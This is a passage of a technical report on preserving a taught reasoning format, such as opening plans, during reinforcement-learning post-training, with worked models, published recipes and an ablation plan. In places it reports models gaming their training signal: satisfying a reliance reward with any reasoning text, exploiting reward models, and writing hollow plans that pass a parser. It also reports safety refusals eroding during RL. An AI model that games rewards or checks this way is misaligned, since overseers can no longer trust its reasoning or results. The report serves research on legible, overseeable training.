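The law would need separate measures for the plan's form, its meaning and the answer's dependence on it, since these can change at different rates. Even a direct test of dependence can be misleading. In *Why2Speak* (2026), rewarding the model for depending on its reasoning did not increase that dependence. The researchers suggest that a model can satisfy such a reward by depending on the presence of reasoning text, whatever it contains. A test should therefore compare the real steps with filler in the same format.

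Researchers would also have to vary the quantities at the start of this section independently. Going from 400 to 800 steps on the same small dataset increases the number of updates, the total compute and the passes over the data together. Adding a run with twice as much data would help separate their effects. The law should also include the success gap between planned and unplanned rollouts, measured throughout training and separately for easy and hard problems.

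The choice of checkpoint can affect a comparison between training methods. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* compares supervised training and reinforcement learning at their best checkpoints and at matched checkpoints. It measures legibility by having another model predict the answer from an unfinished chain of thought, without seeing the problem. A curve over many checkpoints would show more than either comparison, because structure can fall slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

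Repeated runs are essential. When *Why2Speak* trained with the same accuracy reward from three random seeds, the results varied more between seeds than between different rewards. In the two-class model, small initial differences can grow. If one run starts with plans in 94% of rollouts and another with 96%, the second will still have plans in about 85% when the first has fallen to 50%. With only one run per setting, a researcher could easily attribute that gap to a difference in learning rate or training data.

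## Mixing supervised fine-tuning into reinforcement learning

Structure rewards and KL penalties act on text that the model samples, so they provide little signal about plans once plans become rare. A supervised update can raise the probability of an approved example even if the model no longer writes anything like it. Several methods from 2025 keep making supervised updates during reinforcement learning. They were designed to raise accuracy rather than to preserve a taught form, so most of the evidence about structure is indirect.

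### Five schedules

- **Cold start only.** The developer fine-tunes the model on approved examples, then switches to reinforcement learning and never uses the examples again.
- **Alternating blocks.** Training makes some reinforcement-learning updates, then some supervised ones, and repeats. Lewis and colleagues trained their bargaining agents this way.
- **Joint loss.** Every update combines the two objectives, with a weight μ (mu) on the supervised one.
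- **Failed prompts only.** The model attempts each problem several times, and trains on a worked solution only if every attempt fails. ReLIFT, which Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, describe as fine-tuning on the hardest questions between reinforcement-learning updates, follows a similar idea.
- **Retraining on filtered rollouts.** At intervals, the model writes many solutions, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model trains to imitate them before reinforcement learning resumes. Seeded iterated learning had a similar rhythm.

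Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, write the joint loss as

L = (1 − μ) · L_GRPO + μ · L_SFT,

where L_SFT is the average of −log π over the tokens of the expert examples. They point out that μ can describe other schedules too. A cold start sets μ to 1 and then to 0, and alternating blocks switch it back and forth. In their own method, CHORD, μ typically starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.05.

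OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used an earlier form of mixed loss. It added a loss on ordinary pretraining text to reinforcement learning from human preferences, because preference training had lowered the model's scores on some standard language tasks. This reversed much of the drop. Pretraining text helps a model keep its general abilities, but it contains few examples of any particular approved plan.

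### The share of plans that a given weight holds

In the two-class illustration, a supervised example that opens with a plan pushes the log-odds z up by 1 − q, where q is the share of rollouts with plans. If the outcome reward keeps its full weight and the supervised loss has weight μ, then

dz/dt = μ(1 − q) − 0.10 · q(1 − q) = (1 − q)(μ − 0.10q).

The two pushes balance when the share q equals μ/0.10, and the share moves towards this level whether it starts above or below it. A weight μ of 0.05 holds the share at 50%, and 0.08 holds it at 80%. At 0.10 or more, the share rises towards 100%. CHORD's version also scales down the outcome loss, which here raises the share at μ = 0.05 only from 50% to 53%.

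With a structure reward, by contrast, either all rollouts end up with plans or none do in this model. Its push is also proportional to q(1 − q), so it almost vanishes when plans are rare, which is when the supervised push is strongest. If only 0.1% of rollouts still have a plan, a supervised weight of 0.05 brings the share back to 10% in about 100 units of model time. A structure reward of λ = 0.20, twice the minimum needed for plans to spread, takes about 10,000 units.

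The supervised loss also becomes less effective more gradually when the success gap varies. With a structure reward of 0.10, the model stopped planning on the hard problems in the earlier example, where planning lowered accuracy by 15 points. With a supervised weight of 0.10, it would still plan 67% of the time on those problems, provided that the supervised examples include hard problems.

These weights don't transfer directly to a real run. GRPO's division by the standard deviation roughly doubles the push from the outcome reward, so μ = 0.05 would hold only about a quarter of rollouts. CHORD also averages each loss over all its tokens, so a single opening word counts for less in a long example. In its mathematics experiment, the expert solutions averaged 6,132 tokens and the starting model's own solutions averaged 659, so at the start of training the supervised push on an opening word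 would be about nine times weaker than μ alone implies.

Alternating blocks of supervised training and reinforcement learning give the same average balance, but longer blocks make the planned share swing further around it. Suppose one unit of supervised training at full weight follows every 20 units of reinforcement learning. The planned share then moves between about 44% and 56%. If both blocks are twenty times as long, it moves between about 6% and 94%, and the structure of the final model depends on where in the cycle training stops.

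Some schedules remove supervision when the model is already succeeding, even though a plan that doesn't improve success may need that supervision to survive. If the model solves a problem 65% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail only about once in 4,400 groups, so a schedule that supervises only failed prompts would almost never include that problem. Zhang and colleagues also tried setting μ to a threshold minus the average reward, and to zero once the average reward passed the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the supervised loss in the two-class illustration would be off from the start, because both kinds of rollout already succeed more than half the time.

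### How the token weighting changes the push

Several methods give each token of an example its own weight, which can remove the supervised loss's main advantage for structure. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), which proposes a method called Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), gives a formula that makes the differences easy to see. It writes supervised and reinforcement-learning gradients alike as

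gradient = mask · (1/π_ref) · A · ∇π,

where the mask can switch off unstable updates, A is an advantage, and π_ref is a probability that depends on the method. If π_ref is the model's own current probability and A is 1, the formula gives ordinary supervised training, since ∇π/π = ∇log π.

LUFFY, the method in Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, instead sets the denominator to 1 for its demonstrations. This multiplies each token's supervised gradient by the probability the model gives that token, so unlikely tokens have very little influence. To correct this, LUFFY passes the probability π through the function π/(π + 0.1), which shifts the emphasis back towards unlikely tokens. A second version of CHORD multiplies the gradient by π(1 − π) to reduce the influence of tokens with high or very low probability.

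The table applies each rule to the opening token of a plan, with the same overall weight and an advantage of 1.

| Weighting | Push when 1% of rollouts have plans | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised loss | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Model's own probability | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.048 |
| LUFFY's correction | 0.082 | 0.069 | 0.004 |
| CHORD's token weights | 0.010 | 0.125 | 0.002 |

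The second row has the same form as a structure reward, so its effect would again be all or nothing. With CHORD's token weights, the plan survives in the two-class illustration only if μ exceeds 0.10, and keeping it at half requires μ = 0.20. The weights are meant to protect the model's established habits, so they protect whichever habit it currently has. This helps while the model still plans but slows recovery once it has stopped.

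In LUFFY, the demonstration's influence also fades as the model improves. Each group contains seven of the model's own rollouts and one correct demonstration, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The demonstration's advantage is 0.875 if all seven rollouts fail and zero if they all succeed. Its average advantage falls from 0.31 when the model is right 65% of the time to 0.04 when the model is right 95% of the time.

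### What mixing did to accuracy

Yan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for 500 steps on about 45,000 problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They rewarded only correct answers, with no format reward or KL penalty. They compared LUFFY with four alternatives, including a simple joint loss that applied GRPO to seven rollouts and the supervised loss to one demonstration.

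| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three benchmarks outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Supervised only | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| Simple joint loss | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

The simple joint loss did worse in mathematics than either of its parts alone. Models trained with it quickly began writing responses longer than the demonstrations, which Yan and colleagues attribute to imitation of surface patterns. LUFFY scored 44.4% with demonstrations in the group but no correction for unlikely tokens, below reinforcement learning alone. Adding the correction raised the score to 47.8%, and also removing GRPO's limit on update size raised it to 50.1%.

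Fu and colleagues got a more favourable result by simply adding the two losses. In a preliminary test on the same base model, training on this sum was more efficient than supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, and performed better than reinforcement learning alone. The two teams may have balanced the losses differently, and neither result establishes whether a joint loss is harmful in general.

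Fu and colleagues then built SRFT, which applies a supervised loss to the demonstrations, adds them to the GRPO group as LUFFY does, and also learns from the model's own attempts. Its supervised weight is 0.5 · exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the model's output. SRFT averaged 59.1% on five mathematics benchmarks. Its average fell to 55.1% when the researchers fixed the supervised weight at 1, and to 56.2% when they fixed a similar weight on the model's own successes. In their tests, LUFFY scored 55.5%, an ordinary cold start followed by reinforcement learning scored 54.5%, and ReLIFT scored 54.0%.

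SRFT's weighting may preserve approved reasoning structure better than a schedule that phases out the supervised loss. Reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy, which raises SRFT's weight on the supervised loss, so the supervised examples keep their influence as the model becomes more certain.

Zhang and colleagues found that without token weights in CHORD, a constant μ did worse than a decaying one. Constant values of 0.1 and 0.5 lowered the reward, and 0.02 gave little improvement over reinforcement learning alone. They argue that a constant μ pulls the model between two styles of reasoning. But with CHORD's token weights, a constant μ of 0.1 worked well. On one set of competition problems, it scored 62.5%, compared with 60.8% for the decaying version, 58.4% for a thorough cold start followed by reinforcement learning, and 52.1% for reinforcement learning alone.

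A developer who wants the model to keep a plan therefore faces a conflict. If the plan lowers accuracy, the model will keep it only with continued supervised training, but the decaying schedules work partly by reducing the weight on that training. CHORD retains some of it by keeping the weight at or above 0.05. The conflict should also be milder than in these experiments when the examples resemble what the model already writes, because the supervised and reinforcement learning losses would then conflict mainly over the plan.

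### Starting the model partway through a solution

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, use demonstrations in another way. Their method, Unified Fine-Tuning, gives the model the first part of a worked solution as a hint and lets it finish:

1. Choose how many sentences of the solution to reveal, up to five. The expected share starts near 95% and falls smoothly to 5% over the first 300 steps.
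2. Sample the rest of the solution from the model and apply the outcome reward to it.
3. Add a supervised loss on the hint, so that the model also learns to write that part itself.
4. After step 300, train for another 200 steps without hints.

Hints help when a model almost never finds the answer alone. Liu and colleagues prove that, for solutions with H steps and B choices at each step, some problems require exploring at least Bᴴ/4 complete solutions to reach a 50% success rate. With ten choices and five steps, that is 25,000. Their bound for a version with hints grows only as a power of H.

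A supervised stage before reinforcement learning can help a weak model but hold back a stronger one. In the UFT experiments on number puzzles, mathematics and logic, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 3.3% with reinforcement learning alone, 7.3% with a supervised cold start first and 9.5% with UFT. A model with 3 billion parameters reached 32.2% with reinforcement learning alone, 30.9% with UFT and only 17.3% with the cold start first.

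Hints of this kind seem well suited to plans, because the plan comes first. A developer could reveal the approved plan and have the model carry it out, so that the outcome reward could improve execution before it can favour skipping the plan. But the last 200 steps of UFT contain no supervision, so the model would start to drop a plan that lowers its success rate then.

### Whether the demonstrated style survives

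Nearly all of these results concern accuracy or entropy. The CHORD experiments come closest to testing whether models retain the form of the supervised reasoning, because they compare response lengths. The expert, DeepSeek-R1, wrote much longer solutions than the models being trained, so length is a rough sign of how much of its style they kept. Zhang and colleagues gave some models one pass over the expert examples and trained others until supervised accuracy peaked. The table shows average response length in tokens.

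| Training | Mathematics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Expert examples | 6,132 | 315 |
| Starting model | 659 | 147 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1,423 | 118 |
| One supervised pass | 9,966 | 259 |
| One supervised pass, then reinforcement learning | 1,322 | 119 |
| Thorough supervised training | 8,442 | 527 |
| Thorough supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 4,830 | 489 |
| CHORD with decaying μ | 6,081 | 197 |
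| CHORD with token weights | 2,444 | 120 |

After one supervised pass, reinforcement learning brought response length almost exactly to what it would have been without any supervised examples. After thorough supervised training, responses kept more of the expert's length, which is consistent with a firmly taught form taking longer to lose. The mathematics reward penalized responses that hit the length limit, which could explain some of the shortening there, but the same pattern appeared in tool use, where the reward had no such penalty.

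In mathematics, CHORD with a decaying μ ended with responses close to the expert's in length, and samples showed that the model had fully adopted the expert's wordy style. In tool use, where short responses did well, the same method kept much less of this style. Both continued supervision and the style's usefulness for the task seem to have affected how much of it survived. Length doesn't measure whether a response keeps a particular plan, however, because a model can be wordy without following the expert's steps.

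Yan and colleagues measured similarity more directly, comparing responses to 1,000 held-out problems with DeepSeek-R1's solutions using BLEU, the measure of shared word sequences from the translation experiments. The supervised model scored 57.5, LUFFY 44.8 and reinforcement learning alone 8.8. LUFFY therefore learned much of DeepSeek-R1's wording under an outcome reward. However, its base model had not been taught that wording first, so the test shows that a model can acquire a form during reinforcement learning but doesn't show whether it would keep one it had already learned. A BLEU score for supervised training followed by reinforcement learning would have been more useful here, but they don't report one.

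A model can also copy an expert's wording without the reasoning behind it. On one geometry problem, the supervised model imitated the expert's habit of writing "wait" and reconsidering, but it kept redefining the same terms and ended by repeating fragments of the word "diagonal".

### How far each kind of update moves a model

Supervised updates can damage other abilities while restoring a form of reasoning. Fu and colleagues compared a model's token probabilities before and after training. Supervised training changed them throughout the response, while reinforcement learning changed a small subset and left most of the others nearly unchanged.

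Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much a model forgets under supervised fine-tuning and under reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, in dozens of runs with different settings. Each run used either supervised examples or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and code. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had lost much less performance on these benchmarks.

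The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. In a small image-labelling experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. For the language models, it explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it samples from the model itself, and so tends to find a solution close to the original model. Training on correct samples without penalizing wrong ones also changed the model relatively little.

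Supervised training could cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning when its examples were close to the model's own outputs. In the image experiment, labels chosen to minimize the divergence led to even less forgetting. A model fine-tuned on outputs from one already trained with reinforcement learning had the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as that model.

None of this guarantees that reinforcement learning keeps a plan. The benchmarks tested abilities, and a model can drop a plan without moving far from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, averaging over what the original model would write rather than what the trained model writes. If plans fall from 95% of rollouts to 0.1%, the divergence at the opening decision is about 3.0 nats under the usual penalty and 6.4 under their measure. Their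 measure keeps growing as plans vanish, so it is the better warning sign for lost structure.

Fu and colleagues also saw a hint of erosion after a cold start. They mapped models by the similarity of their output probabilities. On this map, supervised training moved the model far from the base model, and later reinforcement learning moved it part of the way back. In another run, 350 supervised steps before reinforcement learning led to a temporary drop in performance, which they attribute partly to the model forgetting what the examples had taught.

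Waiting until after reinforcement learning to repair the model's reasoning structure can lower accuracy. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions after reinforcement learning, average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 37.4%. Adding a KL constraint raised it only to 38.3%. A final supervised pass might restore a plan lost during reinforcement learning, but examples this far from the model's own reasoning could undo much of the gain.

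### Choosing examples the model can learn from

A weaker expert can be a better teacher than a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1 with a weaker Qwen model whose concise style was closer to that of the model in training. On tool use, a cold start followed by reinforcement learning improved from 76.1% to 77.7%, and CHORD with a decaying μ improved from 77.6% to 78.1%. The token-weighted version of CHORD hardly changed, going from 78.5% to 78.3%. These differences are small but suggest that methods that imitate the expert more heavily depend more on examples close to the model's own style.

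Training sometimes requires examples that the model could not have written. On a harder set of problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with reinforcement learning found so few correct answers that its reward collapsed to zero, but it kept improving when given LUFFY's demonstrations. Such examples can also harm a weak model. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model tended to collapse when Zhang and colleagues trained it on the same expert data that had helped a larger one. When teaching a plan, a developer can avoid part of this difficulty by having the current model carry out an approved plan in its own words.

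Fixed examples also become less useful as a model improves, because they may contain slower methods or mistakes that it would no longer make, and imitating them undoes some of its progress. Long training on a small set of examples can also narrow the model's range of responses. Yan and colleagues gave models eight attempts at each problem and raised the sampling temperature, which makes responses more varied. The models trained with LUFFY or reinforcement learning alone then solved more problems, while the supervised model solved fewer.

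One way to reduce the conflict is to apply the supervised loss only to the tokens that carry the structure:

L_mask = −Σ mₜ · log π(y*ₜ) / Σ mₜ,

where mₜ is 1 for a structural token of the example y* and 0 for any other. If headings make up 60 of 560 tokens, an ordinary average gives them about 11% of the weight. The mask gives them all of it, so a much smaller μ would have the same effect on the plan, and the model would be free to improve its arithmetic. As with a weighted KL penalty, the mask should cover the planned items as well as the headings.

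No experiment here masks the loss in this way. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who applied the loss only to the 5% of tokens where the model was most uncertain. This beat reinforcement learning alone on all three mathematics benchmarks, so a loss on a small share of tokens can still help. However, giving more weight to the most surprising tokens worked badly, cutting accuracy on one benchmark from 55.0% to 34.4%. If plans become rare, their opening tokens will be among the surprising ones, which is a reason to intervene before that happens.

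### Filtering the model's own solutions

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as Liu and colleagues describe it, trains the model on its own correct solutions, as expert iteration does. The examples stay current and close to the model's own style, but filtering only for correctness does not ensure that the model keeps writing plans. In the two-class illustration, each round of perfect imitation multiplies the odds of a plan by 0.60/0.70, so the share of rollouts with plans falls from 95% to 50% after about 19 rounds.

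To preserve the plan, the filter has to check structure as well:

1. Sample 16 solutions to each problem from the current model.
2. Keep those with the right answer that also pass the structure check.
3. Limit how many solutions any one problem contributes, so that easy problems don't dominate.
4. Fine-tune on what remains, together with some of the original approved examples.
5. Measure accuracy and structure fidelity on held-out prompts before reinforcement learning resumes.

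If 5% of rollouts have plans and 60% of those succeed, about 39% of problems will yield at least one usable solution. On harder problems, where only 10% of rollouts with plans succeed, about 8% will. The original examples in step 4 help make up for the missing solutions. The developer could also use constrained decoding to make responses open with "Plan", then train the model to imitate the successful responses without the constraint.

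The structure check determines which solutions the model trains on, so a weak check can do lasting harm. If the parser accepted empty plans, the model would train on them and produce more of them each round. A person can catch this by reading a sample of the retained solutions before each round, while the earlier checkpoint is still available.

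## How published training recipes combine these choices

Most released models go through several training stages with different data, rewards and limits, so their technical reports describe a combination that worked without showing which parts were necessary. DeepSeek's sequence of stages is the best documented.

### From DeepSeek-R1-Zero to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised examples of reasoning. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to using the required tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

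R1-Zero had no supervised training on reasoning, so it had no supervised structure to lose, but its reasoning still changed a great deal. The count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Part of this growth must come from longer responses, and DeepSeek doubled the token limit at step 8,200. The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, and the model followed it with only a bare final answer.

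DeepSeek then built R1 in four stages:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The preferred form began by making sense of the problem, then reasoned in the first person with reflection and verification. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of these examples.
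2. **First reinforcement learning.** The settings were close to R1-Zero's, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. **Second supervised stage.** The new model wrote solutions to a large set of problems. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones, after removing reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks.
4. **Second reinforcement learning.** This ran for 1,700 steps at a lower sampling temperature, because higher ones produced incoherent text. Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness joined in only for the last 400 steps, since longer use led the model to exploit them.

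For the third stage, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the filtered text rather than continuing from the second-stage model, according to an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*. The first reinforcement-learning stage therefore influenced the new model only through the solutions that passed the filter. Seeded iterated learning also passed a language on through filtered examples, but each student continued from the previous one.

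| Model | Last stage completed | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Instruction following (IF-Eval) | Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Cold start | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | First reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Second supervised stage | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
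| R1 | Second reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to its small cold-start dataset. But Dev1 had not yet had any reinforcement learning of its own, and those few thousand examples had still raised the base model's AIME score most of the way to R1-Zero's. A low score right after a cold start is a poor reason to abandon a reasoning format. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), supervised training on a new format cut a 4-billion-parameter model's average from 62.9% to 48.1%, and reinforcement learning then added 29.9 points.

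### Why the comparison does not isolate a cause

The cold start may not explain R1's better readability, because R1 also had a language reward, a second round of filtered examples, other kinds of task and learned reward models. R1 used about 41,000 GPU-hours of training against R1-Zero's 101,000, which might explain why it never caught up with R1-Zero on GPQA. Its cold-start examples also came from R1-Zero, so its full training history includes the longer run. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the exact composition of those examples is unknown.

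The cold start does not seem to have been enough by itself. The smaller DeepSeek model described earlier had learned from the same cold-start data, but its language consistency still declined without a language reward. By the third stage, after both a cold start and a language reward, DeepSeek was still filtering solutions because the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". It does not report how many solutions it rejected for this reason or a readability score for each stage, so how much each step improved readability is unknown.

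The last stage also put some direct pressure on the reasoning's content, because the harmlessness reward model scored the whole response, reasoning included, while the helpfulness model scored only the final summary. DeepSeek does not report whether this pressure changed what the reasoning disclosed.

### Five recipes side by side

A review of open-weight training practices found that recipes commonly begin with a cold start on long reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning with checkable answers and then general training against reward models. R1 follows this order, but some recipes omit the first or last step. *Magistral* (2025) describes how Mistral trained Magistral Medium from an existing chat model using reinforcement learning alone. JetBrains stopped training Mellum 2, the coding model with the trigger-word penalty discussed earlier, after supervised training and one stage of reinforcement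 learning.

| | R1-Zero | R1 | Magistral Medium | Mellum 2 Instruct | Mellum 2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | None | Thousands of rewritten solutions | None | 47 billion tokens, reasoning traces removed | 167 billion tokens, with reasoning traces |
| Outcome reward | Correct answer or passing tests | The same, later with reward models | 0.9 for a correct answer | Automatic checks for each task | Automatic checks for each task |
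| Structure or format reward | Tags, weighted equally with correctness | Tags and share of words in the target language | Format gate worth 0.1, consistent language worth 0.1 | Penalty on hesitation words | None beyond the task checks |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 | 0.001 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Reference refresh | Every 400 steps | Every 400 steps | No reference | No reference | No reference |
| Length control | Token limit, doubled late in training | Token limit | Penalty of up to 0.1 near the limit | Penalty near the limit | Penalty near the limit |
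| Reinforcement learning | 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts | Two stages, the second of 1,700 steps | One stage, with 38,000 mathematics problems plus code | 500 steps of 4,096 rollouts | 100 steps of 4,096 rollouts |
| Later supervised stage | None | 800,000 examples, from the base model again | None | None | None |
| Reported form of reasoning | Hard to read, mixed languages | More readable, but may still switch languages on questions outside Chinese and English | Little language switching with the reward | Unwanted reasoning, reduced by the penalty | Explicit reasoning before the answer |

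None of these recipes relies much on a KL penalty to preserve form. In the two-class illustration, DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001 would preserve plans in only about 1% of rollouts, even if the reference never changed. Mistral dropped the penalty because the model moved far from its starting point anyway and running the reference copy took too much compute. Kojic and colleagues say that recent large open systems have converged on omitting it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 reasoning model omits it, and the training objective in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) has no KL term either. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty and varies its strength by subject, having found that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. A developer could similarly apply a stronger penalty to the kinds of problem where people most need to read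 the plan.

Among these recipes, the Mellum 2 safety results come closest to measuring the loss of something taught by supervision. The supervised data included examples of refusing harmful requests, but the reinforcement-learning data had no safety category. On a test of harmful requests, the share of harmful responses rose from 8.4% to 23.1% over 500 steps of reinforcement learning for the Instruct version, and from 12.2% to 20.6% over 100 steps for the Thinking version. Kojic and colleagues describe this as a known drawback of preference optimization, although their rewards came from automatic checks. They report no run with a KL penalty, so it is unknown whether one would have helped. Refusal is not a form of reasoning, but one would expect a similar loss in a plan that the reward does not protect.

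Smaller details change how strongly a structure reward acts. Mistral and JetBrains both stopped dividing by the standard deviation within each group. In the earlier group of eight correct answers, six with plans, a structure reward of 0.1 then gives advantages of +0.025 with a plan and −0.075 without one (before Mistral's rescaling across the batch), compared with +0.58 and −1.73 in standard GRPO. The structure reward keeps its intended weight, but the extra protection that all-correct groups provided mostly disappears. Many recipes also discard groups in which every response gets the same score. If the filter uses only correctness, it discards every all-correct group, including those where the structure reward would have separated the responses, so the filter should compare total rewards.

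Step counts are especially misleading when comparing these recipes. *MiMo-V2.6* describes about 25,000 rollouts per step, so 16 of its steps generate roughly as many rollouts as the whole reinforcement-learning run for Mellum 2 Thinking.

The open model family described in *Olmo 3* (2025) may already allow a cleaner comparison than R1 with R1-Zero. Some versions go through a supervised stage, then training on pairs of better and worse responses, then reinforcement learning. Others go straight from the same base model to reinforcement learning. Researchers could score the reasoning of all these checkpoints without training anything, though the versions differ in their data as well as their stages. *Olmo 3* also suggests that late supervised repairs can do harm. Further fine-tuning on the better response from each pair lowered every score in its comparison, while training on the pairs themselves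 brought gains.

### A worked run for the numbered-plan model

Suppose a developer trains the numbered-plan model with an outcome reward and wants to keep its plans. The numbers here are illustrative. The parser accepts the fine-tuned model's output on 475 of 500 held-out prompts (95%). The developer sets a minimum pass rate of 90%, saves and scores a checkpoint every 50 steps, and checks a smaller sample for empty plans and for answers that don't reflect a changed step.

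The counts below follow the two-class illustration, scaled so that compliance reaches 90% at about step 225.

| Step | Responses that pass | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 475 | 95.0% |
| 50 | 472 | 94.4% |
| 100 | 468 | 93.6% |
| 150 | 462 | 92.4% |
| 200 | 455 | 91.0% |
| 250 | 444 | 88.8% |

If the developer did nothing, compliance would fall to 73% by step 400 and 45% by step 500. A floor of 90% therefore gives useful warning, whereas a floor of 70% would leave fewer than 100 steps before half the responses lacked a plan. DeepSeek's refresh schedule would make the decline worse, because at step 400 it would adopt a reference model that writes a plan only 73% of the time.

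One score below the 90% floor is not proof of a fall. If the true share were 91%, a test of 500 prompts would still come out below 90% about a fifth of the time. The developer reads the 56 failures and finds that four hit the token limit, but counting those as passes would raise the score only to 89.6%. A second set of 500 prompts confirms the fall. The trained model passes 441 of them and the starting model passes 474, so the new prompts are not unusually hard.

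The training logs already contain the evidence needed to locate the pressure. With 512 rollouts per step, the last 50 steps include about 2,500 rollouts without a plan. The developer compares these with rollouts on the same prompts that do include a plan, because a raw comparison could merely reflect which problems are hard for the model.

| What the logs or tests show | Likely pressure | First setting to try |
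|---|---|---|
| Unplanned rollouts succeed more often | Outcome reward | Add a structure reward |
| Success is equal, but planned rollouts earn less | Length penalty | Exempt a limited number of heading tokens |
| Success and reward are equal, and other habits are drifting too | General drift | Lower the learning rate or add a KL penalty |
| Compliance holds, but plans are empty or unused | Weak structure check | Improve the check before raising its weight |

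In this run, which has no length penalty, planned rollouts succeed 60% of the time and unplanned ones 70%. The outcome reward is the likely cause.

The developer changes only one setting, adding a structure reward of 0.15, which is above the 0.10 gap. If the developer also lowered the learning rate and compliance recovered, nobody would know which change to keep. A lower learning rate can also hide the problem by delaying it.

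The developer resumes training from step 100, the last good checkpoint. Step 200 is above the floor, but the decline was well under way by then, while the shortfall of 1.4 points at step 100 could easily be chance. The developer restores the optimizer's state along with the model and confirms that the plans at step 100 still pass the content and dependence checks. Resuming there loses 150 steps of training.

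The two-class model predicts compliance of about 95% when the new run reaches step 250. If compliance falls again, the gap may have grown, or it may be wider on hard problems. If compliance recovers but results on the changed-step test get worse, the model has probably learned to write plans to satisfy the parser. The developer may eventually have to decide whether a readable plan is worth the loss in accuracy.

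### A small ablation plan

The worked run might preserve the plans, but we still wouldn't know whether a different remedy would have done so more efficiently. A factorial experiment, which tries every combination of settings, can separate the effects of the three main candidates. These values are also illustrative. The last column gives the long-run share of plans in the two-class model when only that remedy is on.

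| Remedy | Off | On | Planned share with this remedy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β | 0 | 0.1 | 87% |
| Structure reward, λ | 0 | 0.15 | Near 100% |
| Supervised loss, μ | 0 | 0.08 | 80% |

Turning each of the three remedies on or off gives eight combinations. Running each combination with three random seeds takes 24 runs of 500 steps. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) also averages its learning curves over three seeds, but three is a bare minimum given how much results varied between seeds in some of the experiments described earlier.

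Three more runs, for a total of 27, should use the supervised loss on the same solutions with the plans removed. They would help distinguish the benefit of training on plans from the benefit of extra practice on correct solutions.

Every run should start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and use the same problems, token limit, sampling temperature and number of rollouts, with no length penalty and a fixed reference model. The developer scores compliance, accuracy and dependence on the steps at the same checkpoints in every run, separately for easy and hard prompts. The developer also continues runs that fall below the floor.

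The factorial design uses the runs efficiently. If final compliance varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, comparing all 12 runs that have a KL penalty with the 12 that don't gives a standard error of 1.6 points. Testing each remedy only against an unprotected baseline would take 48 runs to match that precision.

That average can mislead when remedies overlap. If the structure reward already keeps compliance near 100%, adding a KL penalty can't raise it much, so its average effect will look small even if it works well alone. The developer should therefore also compare each single remedy with the unprotected runs. With three seeds per setting, the standard error is about 3.3 points, which is small enough to detect a fall to 45% but too large to rank two remedies that both end near 90%.

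A ranking of the remedies would also depend on the strengths chosen. A structure reward of 0.15 might work better than a KL coefficient of 0.1 but worse than one of 0.3. Before choosing a remedy, the developer could test the two best at two more strengths each, with three seeds per setting (12 more runs), and compare how much accuracy each loses at the same level of compliance.
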